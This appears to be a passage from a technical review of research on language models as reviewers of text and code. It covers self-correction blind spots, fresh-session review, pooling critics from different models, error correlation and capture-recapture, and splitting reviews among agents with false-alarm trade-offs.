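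In the whole-paper test by Tu and colleagues, Claude was, if anything, better at finding errors it had planted itself. It found 46% of them, compared with 27% to 39% of those planted by each of the other seven models. A model may look for the kinds of error it would think of planting.

These errors were deliberate, though, and the critic received each paper as somebody else's work. A model checking its own answer may miss a mistake because the mistake is its own, or because it doesn't know enough to spot it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these two explanations.

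Tsui gave a model a question with a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, in two ways with identical wording. In one condition, the wrong answer was in the user's message. In the other, Tsui put it in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and let the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the sum when the user had written it, but ended its turn without a correction when the error appeared to be its own.

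The full test had 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with inserted errors, and 448 harder problems with errors that models had really made. Tsui measured how often a model reached the right answer in each condition and defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn ÷ success rate with the error in the user's turn).

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's turn but only 28% of those in its own, its blind spot is 65%, because 28% is 65% lower than 80%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, none of which was a reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers). Two commercial models also had blind spots, 41% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

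Since the models could correct many of these errors when a user made them, lack of knowledge can't explain the gap. Tsui attributes it to the examples that teach ordinary models to answer questions, which rarely show anyone noticing and correcting a mistake. In most of those datasets, the typical example has no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while in two large datasets generated by reasoning models, it has 30 in one and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%, and adding "Wait" after the error, without further training, reduced it by 89%.

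Tsui also calculated the average difference in two small models' internal activity between the two conditions. Shifting the activity along this difference made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn. This supports the idea that an error's position in the conversation matters, not just its content. It doesn't show that a model recognises its own writing, because the models hadn't written most of these errors, so Tsui limits the claim to a model's role in the conversation.

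If the role is what matters, a model should review its work better in a new session, where the text arrives from outside. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this prediction on the 30 Korean texts with 150 planted errors that Song also used in the two studies discussed earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the texts, and it reviewed them under four conditions:

| Review by Claude | What it could see | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
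|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the text | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Fresh session with the request | The text and the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| One review in the same session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Second review in the same session | The whole conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004). It did not significantly beat a single review in the same session (*p* = 0.26), which had a slightly higher detection rate but lower precision. The difference from a fresh session that included the original request was borderline (*p* = 0.057).

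The first version of the paper claimed that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. That claim came from the first of three runs, in which the fresh session had an F1 of 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song later found that, in one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of findings also appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files. Song excluded the run because the descriptions might not be unedited model output. With it included, the fresh session would again have beaten all three alternatives. The conclusion is weak because it depends on whether this one doubtful run is counted, and the paper is a single-author preprint that tests one model.

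Claude also wrote its fresh-session reviews in English and its same-session reviews in Korean, which makes the two sets harder to compare. Claude may reason better in English, but Song's keyword matcher may have given the English reviews too little credit. The data don't show which effect was larger.

One review in the same session did about as well as a fresh one, despite the large blind spot Tsui found, possibly because Song explicitly asked Claude to look for errors, whereas Tsui's models carried on from the mistake. A request for a review may work somewhat like the word "Wait". Claude Opus 4.6 is also much newer than the models in Tsui's main test.

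Tsui's results on natural errors suggest that a model can still miss its own mistakes in a fresh session, even when they are presented as someone else's work. Tsui collected mistakes in mathematics and factual answers that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own mistakes as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or had it and not used it.

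## How much do independent critics add when their findings are pooled?

In Tsui's test, models caught few of their own natural mistakes even when the mistakes seemed to come from someone else. If a model keeps missing the same flaws, a second review by a different model might help more than a second review by the same one. The added benefit depends on how often the two models miss the same flaws.

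### The pooling formula

Suppose critic A catches a share *rA* of the planted flaws and critic B catches a share *rB*. The pool misses a flaw only when both critics miss it. If they are independent, so that a miss by one says nothing about whether the other will miss, both miss a flaw with probability (1 − *rA*)(1 − *rB*). The pool therefore catches

1 − (1 − *rA*)(1 − *rB*) = *rA* + *rB* − *rA*·*rB*.

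Adding the two rates double-counts the flaws that both critics catch, so the last term subtracts them once. Two independent critics that each catch 60% of the flaws should together catch 60 + 60 − 36, or 84%.

Almost any second critic raises the detection rate, even if it isn't independent of the first, because it only has to catch one flaw that the first missed. The rise has to be compared with what independent critics would achieve.

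The *error correlation*, *ρ*, measures how far two critics are from independence. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same flaws. With this correlation, the pool catches

*rA* + *rB* − *rA*·*rB* − *ρ*√[*rA*(1 − *rA*)·*rB*(1 − *rB*)].

The two critics that catch 60% of flaws each would together catch 84% if their findings were independent, 77% if the correlation were 0.3, and 70% if it were 0.6.

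### Adding an outside reviewer

The most detailed test of a second model is Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which uses the 30 Korean texts with 150 planted errors. In four of its ten conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 reviews texts it wrote. In the other six, the reviewer is GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the request that produced the text. Each condition includes three reviews of every text, for a total of 900 sessions.

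These are the average results for reviewers that saw only the text:

| Reviewer | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

None of the outside reviewers' F1 scores differed significantly from Claude's. But similar scores don't show whether two reviewers catch the same errors. For that, Song compared the individual errors that Claude and GPT-5.4 matched in the first of the three runs:

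| | GPT-5.4 caught it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude caught it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

Together, the two critics caught 85 errors, or 56.7%. Independent critics with the same individual rates would both catch about 24 of the same errors and would catch about 96 in all. The pair caught 21 more errors than GPT-5.4 alone, while independent critics would have caught 32 more. These counts imply an error correlation of about 0.31.

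A second review by Claude raised its total only from 56 to 64 (42.7%), a total GPT-5.4 matched by itself. The mixed pair's lead over two Claude reviews is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). But the pair did not significantly beat two GPT-5.4 reviews, so its lead may come from including the better reviewer.

The results by error type also suggest that GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer overall, not just in the areas where Claude was weak. When GPT-5.4 also saw the original request, it had a higher average detection rate than Claude on all five types, from factual errors (58% against 48%) to missing functionality (21% against 19%).

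Claude also wrote the texts and, according to Song's logs, planted the errors. GPT-5.4 therefore differs from Claude in at least three ways: it is a different model, it may be a stronger one, and it didn't write what it reviews. To separate these effects, researchers would need texts by several models, with each model reviewing its own texts and the others'.

A third model added very little. When Song included a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the total rose from 85 errors to 87.

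### How much do two lists overlap?

*Jaccard similarity*, a common measure of overlap, is the number of flaws both critics caught divided by the number at least one caught. For Claude and GPT-5.4 it is 35 ÷ 85, or 41%.

A similarity of 41% is higher than the roughly 25% expected from independent critics with the same detection rates. The expected similarity rises with the detection rate, from 25% when two independent critics each catch 40% of the flaws to 67% when each catches 80%. A similarity of 41% can therefore mean that two weak critics share many blind spots, or that two strong ones share very few. The measure also leaves out the flaws that both critics missed.

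The overlap between different models is more informative when compared with the overlap between two reviews by the same model. On average, two fresh reviews by Claude shared 52% of their findings and two by GPT-5.4 shared 59%. Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%, and Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash shared 37%. Changing the model seems to change what a review finds, although Song points out that different detection rates could also lower the overlap.

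Overlap is even harder to interpret when nobody has checked the findings. In a small security audit of two software libraries, Song had three models review the code from the viewpoint of an attacker, a defender and a designer. The average similarity between findings was 0.23 when the viewpoint changed and 0.15 when the model changed. But nobody confirmed that the reported problems were real, and critics that invent different problems will also overlap little.

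### Code and documents

Which reviewer scored higher depended on the kind of text. These F1 scores come from ten texts of each kind:

| Text | Claude, fresh session | GPT-5.4, text only | GPT-5.4, text and request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 29.8% | 37.2% |
| Technical tutorials | 24.5% | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 25.8% | 15.4% |

Claude scored higher than all the outside reviewers on code. On tutorials, all six outside conditions (30% to 42%) scored higher than all four Claude conditions (17% to 25%). Song suggests that a model understands the programming patterns it used itself, while an outside reviewer brings different expectations to a document. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the scores have no confidence intervals.

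Claude's advantage on code came from making fewer unmatched complaints. Its precision was 46.9%, compared with 35.6% for GPT-5.4 with the request, but GPT-5.4 detected slightly more of the errors (40.0% against 36.7%). The difference in detection matters when critics are pooled, because a second critic helps only by catching errors the first missed.

The keyword matcher's difficulty with Claude's English reviews probably doesn't explain the whole reversal on tutorials, because Claude also scored poorly on them in conditions where it wrote mostly in Korean.

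### Estimating what both critics missed

The overlap between two lists can also provide an estimate of the total number of flaws, as in the Air Force report's example of two debuggers. This is called *capture-recapture*. If the critics catch *nA* and *nB* flaws and share *m*, the estimate is

*nA* × *nB* ÷ *m*.

In the first run, Claude caught 35 of the 64 errors that GPT-5.4 caught, or 55%. If GPT-5.4's catches were a fair sample of all the errors, Claude's 56 catches would also be about 55% of the total, which would then be 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or about 102. Song does not make this calculation, but it uses the published counts. By this estimate, about 17 errors would remain after both reviews, but 150 errors were planted and 65 remained.

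The estimate is too low because GPT-5.4's catches over-represent errors that are easy for both models. Suppose both models can find 100 of the 150 errors and neither can ever find the other 50. If they search independently and catch 56 and 64 of the first 100, they will share about 36 catches and find about 84 errors in all. These counts are almost the same as the real ones, but no one could infer the other 50 errors from the two lists of catches. A gradual range from easy to hard errors could produce the same counts, so the real number of errors that neither model can find may not be 50.

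Software engineers face the same problem with human reviewers, and have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several such models, found none accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and reported substantial underestimates of the number of faults. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam improved the estimate with a correction based on past experience. Planted flaws could provide a similar correction for language models if they are about as hard to find as natural ones.

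The estimate can be much more accurate when critics catch most of the flaws. Song also tested fact-checking on 12 news articles with 43 known errors. Over three reviews each, Claude caught 24 of them and GPT-5.4 caught 33, with 20 in common. The same formula estimates a total of about 40, close to the actual 43.

False complaints can instead raise the estimated total, because when each critic makes different ones, they lengthen both lists without adding to the overlap. Anyone using the method on a real document should therefore check the findings first, then treat the estimate as a likely minimum.

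### Eleven systems and seven omissions

Litvak's test on psychology papers used a larger pool, with nine configurations of general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The best single system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the worst, Reviewer3, caught 30. The general models together caught 91, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models together caught 83.3% of the errors, while the best of them alone caught 71.6%.

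A gain of 22 errors is large, but smaller than would be expected if the critics were independent. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 71%, 60% and 60% of the errors. Three independent critics with those rates would be expected to catch about 95% between them. All eleven systems together caught less than that.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. They include the statement about measures and exclusions described earlier, which Litvak had deleted along with the paper's disclosures about preregistration (a public plan made before the study). Adding another similar model would probably not help catch such errors. A critic that works through a list of required disclosures might do better, as the list-and-check method did with medical notes.

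A lower-scoring critic can add more to a pool than a higher-scoring one. Five other systems caught more errors than Refine.ink, which caught 57, but Refine.ink added the most to the best single model. It was strong on research design, statistics and internal consistency, and weak on causal inference and incomplete reporting. It cost about 50 dollars per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5. Together, the general models missed only two of the errors that the commercial tools caught.

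Litvak also ran the general models three times each, and the reruns found no additional errors. This would make a different model far more useful than another run of the same one. But Litvak gives no counts for the reruns and didn't vary the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is. Repeat runs did help in other tests. A second review by Claude found eight more errors in Song's first run, and running one model three times raised detection in Liu's credit memos.

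The larger pool also contains many more comments to read. GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning produced 512 comments on the ten papers, while the eleven systems together produced 3,641 before duplicates were removed. Litvak did not measure false positives, so we don't know how many of the remaining comments were correct.

### Evidence from natural bugs

Tests with planted errors may overstate or understate how much different models complement one another on natural flaws. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) offers some evidence from a working software team. Over about two months, two to four models separately reviewed each of 18 pieces of work, mostly code. Of the 154 problems the team confirmed, 87 (56.5%) were each found by only one model.

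The study is an unreviewed preprint about a single team, and its answer key consists almost entirely of problems that the models reported. A problem that every model missed isn't in the key, so the study can't show how many problems the pooled reviews missed. A Claude model also helped draft the key, although Claude models were among the reviewers.

Stone reports that one provider's models catch 33.6% of the problems on average and two providers' models catch 57.1%. These figures exaggerate the value of a second opinion because they count a problem as missed even if the provider's models never reviewed that piece of work. Moonshot's Kimi k2.6, for example, found 47 of the 100 problems in the work it reviewed, but its reported rate is 31% because the calculation divides 47 by all 154 problems. Adding a second provider therefore adds reviews of work that the first provider's models had not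 reviewed.

The overlaps between pairs of models are more useful, because they include only work that both models reviewed. GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max together found 67 problems, and both found 30 of them. The median similarity across pairs was about 0.37. This suggests that different models also find different natural bugs, but we can't compare the overlap with what independent critics would produce, because we don't know which bugs were missed.

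### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Large comparisons on other tasks suggest that models from different companies share blind spots, so adding a few more models to a review probably won't remove most misses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one set of 71 models, the pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

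Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

This measure is more relevant to false complaints than to how well a pool will detect flaws. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't directly show how often both go wrong, which the pooling formula depends on. If models often choose the same wrong answer, an editor shouldn't assume that a complaint is correct just because two of them made it. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

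Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation that the pooling formula needs. They asked models to choose the better of two responses and recorded which choices each model got wrong. To summarise a group, they calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is their average error correlation. The same kind of correction applies to planted flaws that share a document. On 400 pairs of responses, the results were:

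| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Given their average accuracy and correlation, when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

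A leading model and a small one had an average correlation of only 0.07. Mixing strong and weak models therefore produced the most independent group, but not the most accurate one. A weak critic that makes different errors helps a pool only if it also catches flaws that the strong critic misses.

Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. If its answer key names the worse response, every good judge will be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation among their small models. Such mistakes could matter more for leading models, which make few errors of their own.

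In the main test of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The models had to decide whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was correct on 71.8%.

Pooling findings, unlike voting, keeps a flaw on the list even if only one critic reports it. Kohli's counts show why this can be useful. All nine models were wrong on only 51 of the 1,000 items, so at least one was right on the other 949. But at least one was wrong on 710, so keeping every minority opinion would also keep many wrong ones. These counts probably overstate how often all nine models are wrong and how often at least one is, because human annotators disagreed on many of the items and the "correct" answer was the one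 most of them chose.

The correlation also varies with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 prediction questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Song's counts imply a correlation of 0.31 for finding planted errors. Researchers should therefore measure the correlation on the kind of flaw they care about instead of using a figure from another task.

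### False alarms pool too

If a pool flags a clause whenever either critic does, the pooling formula also applies to false alarms. Suppose each critic catches 60% of the flawed clauses and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, and their false alarms are independent. The pool's false-alarm rate is then 5 + 5 − 0.25, or about 10%. Whether the second critic makes the pool better at telling flawed clauses from clean ones depends on how often the two share their misses:

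| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 60% | 5% | 1.90 |
| Two critics, misses uncorrelated | 84% | 10% | 2.29 |
| Two critics, correlation of 0.3 | 77% | 10% | 2.03 |
| Two critics, correlation of 0.6 | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the pair catches more flaws than one critic but is slightly worse at telling real flaws from false ones. Under the usual assumptions of *d′*, a single critic told to flag more readily would do at least as well. If the critics also shared their false alarms, the pair would have a lower false-alarm rate and a higher *d′*.

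Some false alarms in Song's experiment were specific to outside reviewers. A keyword search, whose results nobody checked by hand, attributed 187 of these reviewers' 1,995 unmatched findings to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of the 187, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the text did not exist.

The main tests of pooling different models can't show whether the pool is better at telling flawed texts from clean ones, because none of them measured false alarms on clean texts. But Song ran a smaller check that included clean items, using published results from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of 649 flawed and 251 correct answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The check compared two pairs of reviews. In one, the model that had written the answer reviewed it twice, with differently worded prompts. In the other, a review by Claude 3 Opus replaced one of those two.

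The mixed pair's detection rate was only 0.5 percentage points higher (95% interval −1.2 to +2.2). Mixing raised detection for GPT-4's answers and lowered it for Llama's. The false-alarm rate rose and fell with the detection rate in every part of the test, so the second model may have changed how readily the pair flagged answers more than how well it recognised errors. The models date from early 2024 and gave only a verdict on each answer, so newer critics that write out their findings could behave differently.

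## Does dividing the review among agents help?

In the pools described so far, every critic looks for every kind of flaw. Designers of review systems often divide the work instead. In a 2024 guide to building agents, Schluntz and Zhang of Anthropic write that models generally do better on complex tasks with several considerations if each consideration gets its own call. They give no data to support this. Liu's experiment with credit memos tests a mild version of the idea, with two requirements per call instead of one.

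### One agent or three

A single agent read each memo and judged all six requirements in one call. Three agents using the same model also read each memo, but each judged only two requirements. The first checked the statements about income and the approved credit limit, the second checked the sums and income ratios, and the third checked the repayment record and the employment history. The three agents didn't communicate, and nobody filtered their verdicts.

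Liu added two controls. In the first, each team agent also saw the four requirements it wasn't judging, with a note that other reviewers were responsible for them. In the second, the single agent reviewed the memo three times, which took as many calls as the team. These are the results on the 664 defective and 1,136 clean cases, with the share of defects caught followed by the false-alarm rate:

| Arrangement | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
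|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 61.3%, 16.0% | 79.2%, 4.7% | 82.5%, 1.3% | 99.4%, 0.0% |
| Team | 73.3%, 25.4% | 83.4%, 7.6% | 87.7%, 2.5% | 99.1%, 1.3% |
| Team that sees all six requirements | 75.3%, 27.3% | 81.5%, 6.2% | 85.8%, 1.3% | 99.4%, 0.3% |
| Single agent, at least two of three runs object | 58.9%, 14.0% | 84.0%, 4.8% | 84.3%, 0.3% | 99.7%, 0.0% |
| Single agent, any of three runs objects | 85.4%, 35.1% | 95.6%, 17.4% | 92.9%, 2.9% | 100%, 0.1% |

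Before the test, Liu predicted that the team would catch more of the masked defects, which come with a plausible explanation, and raise more false alarms. Both predictions largely held. On the three models that had missed some masked defects, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of them, and the gain was significant at the strict 98.75% level for Qwen3.5 27B and Haiku. The team raised more false alarms on all four models, and the increase was significant on every model except Haiku.

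These two effects almost cancel out if both kinds of error count equally. Balanced accuracy changed by no more than 2 points on any model, rising slightly on Haiku and falling slightly on Sonnet. The team used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens.

Sonnet's results show that dividing a review among agents can make it worse. The single agent caught every bare and masked defect and raised no false alarms, so the team had almost no room to improve on it. The team caught two fewer defects and raised 15 false alarms.

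The results also differed between requirements, which the totals don't show. On Haiku, the team caught 99% of the defects in the repayment record, compared with 80% for the single agent. But it caught 63% of the wrong income ratios, compared with the single agent's 70%, and had a higher false-alarm rate on that requirement (7.5% compared with 2.7%). Dividing a review may therefore improve one part of it and worsen another.

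Liu ran the team only once per model, so another run might not have given the same gain. On Haiku, four runs of the single-agent prompt caught between 77% and 80% of the masked defects, well below the team's 89%. On Qwen3.5 27B, three repeat runs of the single-agent prompt caught between 74% and 82%, and the team's 82% falls within that range. The gain is therefore more convincing on Haiku than on Qwen.

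### Agents that don't know what the others are checking

Liu read the Sonnet team's 15 false alarms and found that most had the same cause. The agent checking the income statements objected to a sentence that adds a housing allowance to the applicant's monthly income. That sentence belongs under the requirement about sums, which this agent had never seen. The single agent had both requirements and didn't make the mistake.

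This led to the first control. Liu added it after seeing the other results but fixed new predictions before running it. Showing each agent all six requirements reduced false alarms from 15 to 3 on Sonnet and from 28 to 15 on Haiku. The Sonnet result is significant at the strict level, and the Haiku result only at the ordinary 95% level. The change didn't help Qwen3.5 9B, where false alarms rose from 288 to 310.

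On Haiku, the better-informed team caught about 3 percentage points more of the defects than the single agent and raised no more false alarms. The team's prompt both told agents where their responsibilities ended and mentioned the other reviewers, so the clearer responsibilities may have helped, or the mention of other reviewers may simply have made the agents more cautious.

Some of the original team's apparent increase in false alarms comes from the filing problem described earlier, in which an agent quotes a real defect but lists it under the wrong requirement. Without these flags, the team's false-alarm rate on Haiku is no higher than the single agent's. On Sonnet, the increase over the single agent shrinks from 1.3 to 0.6 points, while on Qwen3.5 9B it remains at 8.3 points.

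### Three tries by the same agent

The team compares less well with the second control, which runs the single agent three times and keeps every objection. With Haiku, one run of the single agent caught about 548 of the 664 defects and raised 15 false alarms. The team caught about 582 and raised 28, while the three runs together caught about 617 and raised 33. Repeating the review therefore added about twice as many detections as dividing it did, with only about five more false alarms than the team.

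The difference also appears in the whole-memo results. Of the 279 memos with at least one defect, the single agent on Haiku caught every defect in 174, the team in 205, and the three runs together in 234.

A majority rule keeps an objection only when two of the three runs agree. On Haiku, this rule caught slightly more defects than one run and reduced the false alarms from 15 to about 3. The team still caught 8.7 points more of the masked defects than the majority rule, as Liu had predicted, but the prediction did not hold on Qwen3.5 27B or Sonnet.

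Repeated runs did better than the team on balanced accuracy for both Claude models, by 2.4 points on Haiku and 1.1 on Sonnet. The comparison is less reliable for the Qwen models because their repeated runs used a higher temperature than the team. Liu had not predicted the any-of-three result, so it is exploratory, as are all the balanced accuracy results.

A fairer test compares Haiku's team with repeated runs at the same false-alarm rate, using the line through the three voting rules to estimate what repeated runs would catch. By this measure, the team catches 3.8 points fewer defects. The 95% interval runs from 6.5 points fewer to 0.3 more, so the team may be no worse. The three full reviews also use more tokens than the team. The team's token budget would allow only two full reviews, and Liu didn't score that arrangement.

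### How the reasoning instruction changes the result

For all of these results, the prompt told the agents to consider each requirement once, explain the comparison in at most three sentences, and not revisit a requirement after deciding. Liu added this instruction after a preliminary run in which about 6% of Qwen3.5 27B's calls returned no verdict because the model kept revising its reasoning until it hit the output limit.

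To see what the instruction did, Liu repeated the test without it on 100 of the memos. The single agent then caught more defects. On Haiku, its detection rate for masked defects rose by 7.5 points with no clear rise in false alarms. The effect of dividing the work changed too. This table gives the team's rates minus the single agent's, in percentage points:

| Model | Defects caught, with instruction | Defects caught, without | False alarms, with instruction | False alarms, without |
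|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | +13.3 | +8.4 | +11.0 | +12.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +7.1 | +0.4 | +3.5 | +12.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.2 | +7.1 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.4 | −1.3 | +0.8 | +2.1 |

On Qwen3.5 27B, the team's gain in detection almost disappeared and its extra false alarms more than tripled. Some of this came from 17 team calls that hit the output limit, because Liu counts a missing verdict as an error. But among completed verdicts alone, the team still raised 7.9 points more false alarms and caught only 0.8 points more defects. On Haiku, by contrast, the team gained more without the instruction than with it.

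These comparisons are also exploratory, and a sample of 100 memos leaves wide margins of error. They do show that a designer can't assume the main results will hold under a different prompt. They don't cover long documents. Liu describes a study by Peng and colleagues (2026) in which a model judged long records of a coding agent's work, and its balanced accuracy fell once a call contained four or five criteria. The number of criteria made little difference on shorter reports.

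### When are the extra false alarms worth it?

Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight, but a missed flaw usually costs more than a needless check. Liu derives a rule for deciding whether the exchange is worthwhile. As before, *p* is the share of cases with a flaw, *H* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. If a missed flaw costs *w*M and a false alarm costs *w*F, the expected cost per case is

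*p*(1 − *H*)*w*M + (1 − *p*)*F* *w*F.

The first term is the cost of the flaws it misses, and the second is the cost of its false alarms. Moving from a single agent to a team raises *H* by Δ*H* and *F* by Δ*F*. This saves *p*Δ*H* *w*M on missed flaws and adds (1 − *p*)Δ*F* *w*F for false alarms. The team is cheaper if the saving is larger than the addition, which gives

*w*M ÷ *w*F > (Δ*F* ÷ Δ*H*) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

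If 2% of cases have a flaw, the last factor is 0.98 ÷ 0.02, or 49. For Haiku, Δ*F* ÷ Δ*H* is about 0.22, and 0.22 × 49 is about 11, so the team is worth using only if missing a flaw is worse than raising about 11 false alarms. In 1,000 such cases, 20 would have a flaw, and the team would catch about one more of them than the single agent while raising about 11 more false alarms.

The break-even point was 34 false alarms for Qwen3.5 27B and 38 for Qwen3.5 9B. In the credit memos, where 37% of cases had a defect, it was between 0.4 and 1.3 for all three models. Sonnet had no break-even point because its team caught no more than its single agent.

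These figures are rough. For Qwen3.5 27B, the 95% interval runs from 10 false alarms to 134. The figures also count flags filed under the wrong requirement as errors, so they probably overstate the team's false alarms. They also assume the measured rates would stay the same when flaws are rare.

Missing a wrong income limit in the housing memo could easily do the city more harm than 11 needless checks. But running one agent three times and applying the any-of-three rule would catch about one more flaw in those 1,000 cases than the team on Haiku, while raising about four more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice whenever a missed flaw does more harm than about four false alarms, which is always true when the team is worth using.

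Liu made this comparison for every arrangement in the first table, with flaws in 2% of cases and each missed flaw given the weight of 1 to 200 false alarms. The majority rule had the lowest weighted error up to a weight of about 15 to 55, depending on the model, and the any-of-three rule had the lowest above that. The team never had the lowest, though on Qwen3.5 9B it came close enough that the order could change. The calculation counts errors but not tokens, so it slightly favours the three full reviews.

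### Asking about one kind of error at a time

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, found a similar trade-off in a test on longer texts. They collected 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, had GPT-4o insert errors of 15 types, and asked experts to check them. In one comparison, a model either looked for all types at once or received a separate query for each type. The model got credit only if it quoted the faulty sentence and named the right type of error.

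With the whole document in the prompt, separate queries raised the average detection rate across five configurations of small models from 28.5% to 36.7%, but precision fell from 36.9% to 15.8%. These prompts included a few examples, and prompts without examples gave much the same pattern. The separate queries gave the model many more chances to report something, and He and colleagues didn't give the combined prompt the same number of calls.

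The pattern reversed when they cut the documents into pieces. Separate queries then lowered detection from 38.0% to 29.4% and raised precision from 14.6% to 32.2%. The lower detection is puzzling because more queries should normally produce more findings. The reversal also conflicts with the paper's statement that looking for all types at once consistently gave a higher F1. This half of the table would agree with that statement if its labels for the two kinds of query were switched, so the reversal is weak evidence.

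### Adding a filter

A later stage can remove some of the extra false alarms that a divided team produces. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system with such a stage to find places where a research paper disagrees with its published code. (This is not the Liu who tested the credit memos.) A reviewer who starts from the paper can check whether the code does what the paper claims, but will easily miss something important that appears only in the code. The system therefore searches in both directions, with some agents reading the paper and others the code.

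The researchers tested it on known discrepancies in real papers, which are natural flaws. With GPT-5.4, they obtained these results:

| Arrangement | Discrepancies found | Precision | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 58.7% | 91.5% | 0.71 million |
| Single agent told to search both ways | 64.1% | 84.3% | 0.75 million |
| Plain team | 75.0% | 74.2% | 1.04 million |
| Full system without the filter | 81.5% | 74.3% | not reported |
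| Full system | 80.4% | 93.7% | 0.76 million |

The plain team found more flaws than the single agent but also made more false complaints, as it did with the credit memos. Part of both differences came from the instruction to search both ways rather than from dividing the review. A single agent given that instruction showed a third of the team's gain in detection and about two-fifths of its loss in precision.

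The filter works in two steps. First, the agent that reads the code gets guidance on which kinds of implementation detail are worth reporting. Then an agent that reads the paper discards details that have little to do with the paper's contribution. Storing a model's numbers at lower precision, for example, matters in a paper about compressing models but is probably trivial in a paper about a new way of classifying images.

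Another stage deals with complaints caused by an agent reading too much into a vague sentence. An agent with access to the paper checks whether the complaint rests on something the paper states. If it doesn't, that agent makes the description more exact, and another agent compares the code with it again. Without this stage, the system found 75.0% of the discrepancies, with a precision of 87.3%.

The filter raised precision by 19 points and lowered detection by only 1. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 92 discrepancies, which would mean the filter removed one correct finding. The full system used only 7% more tokens than the single agent, because its agents exchange short structured files and keep a record of the passages they have already searched.

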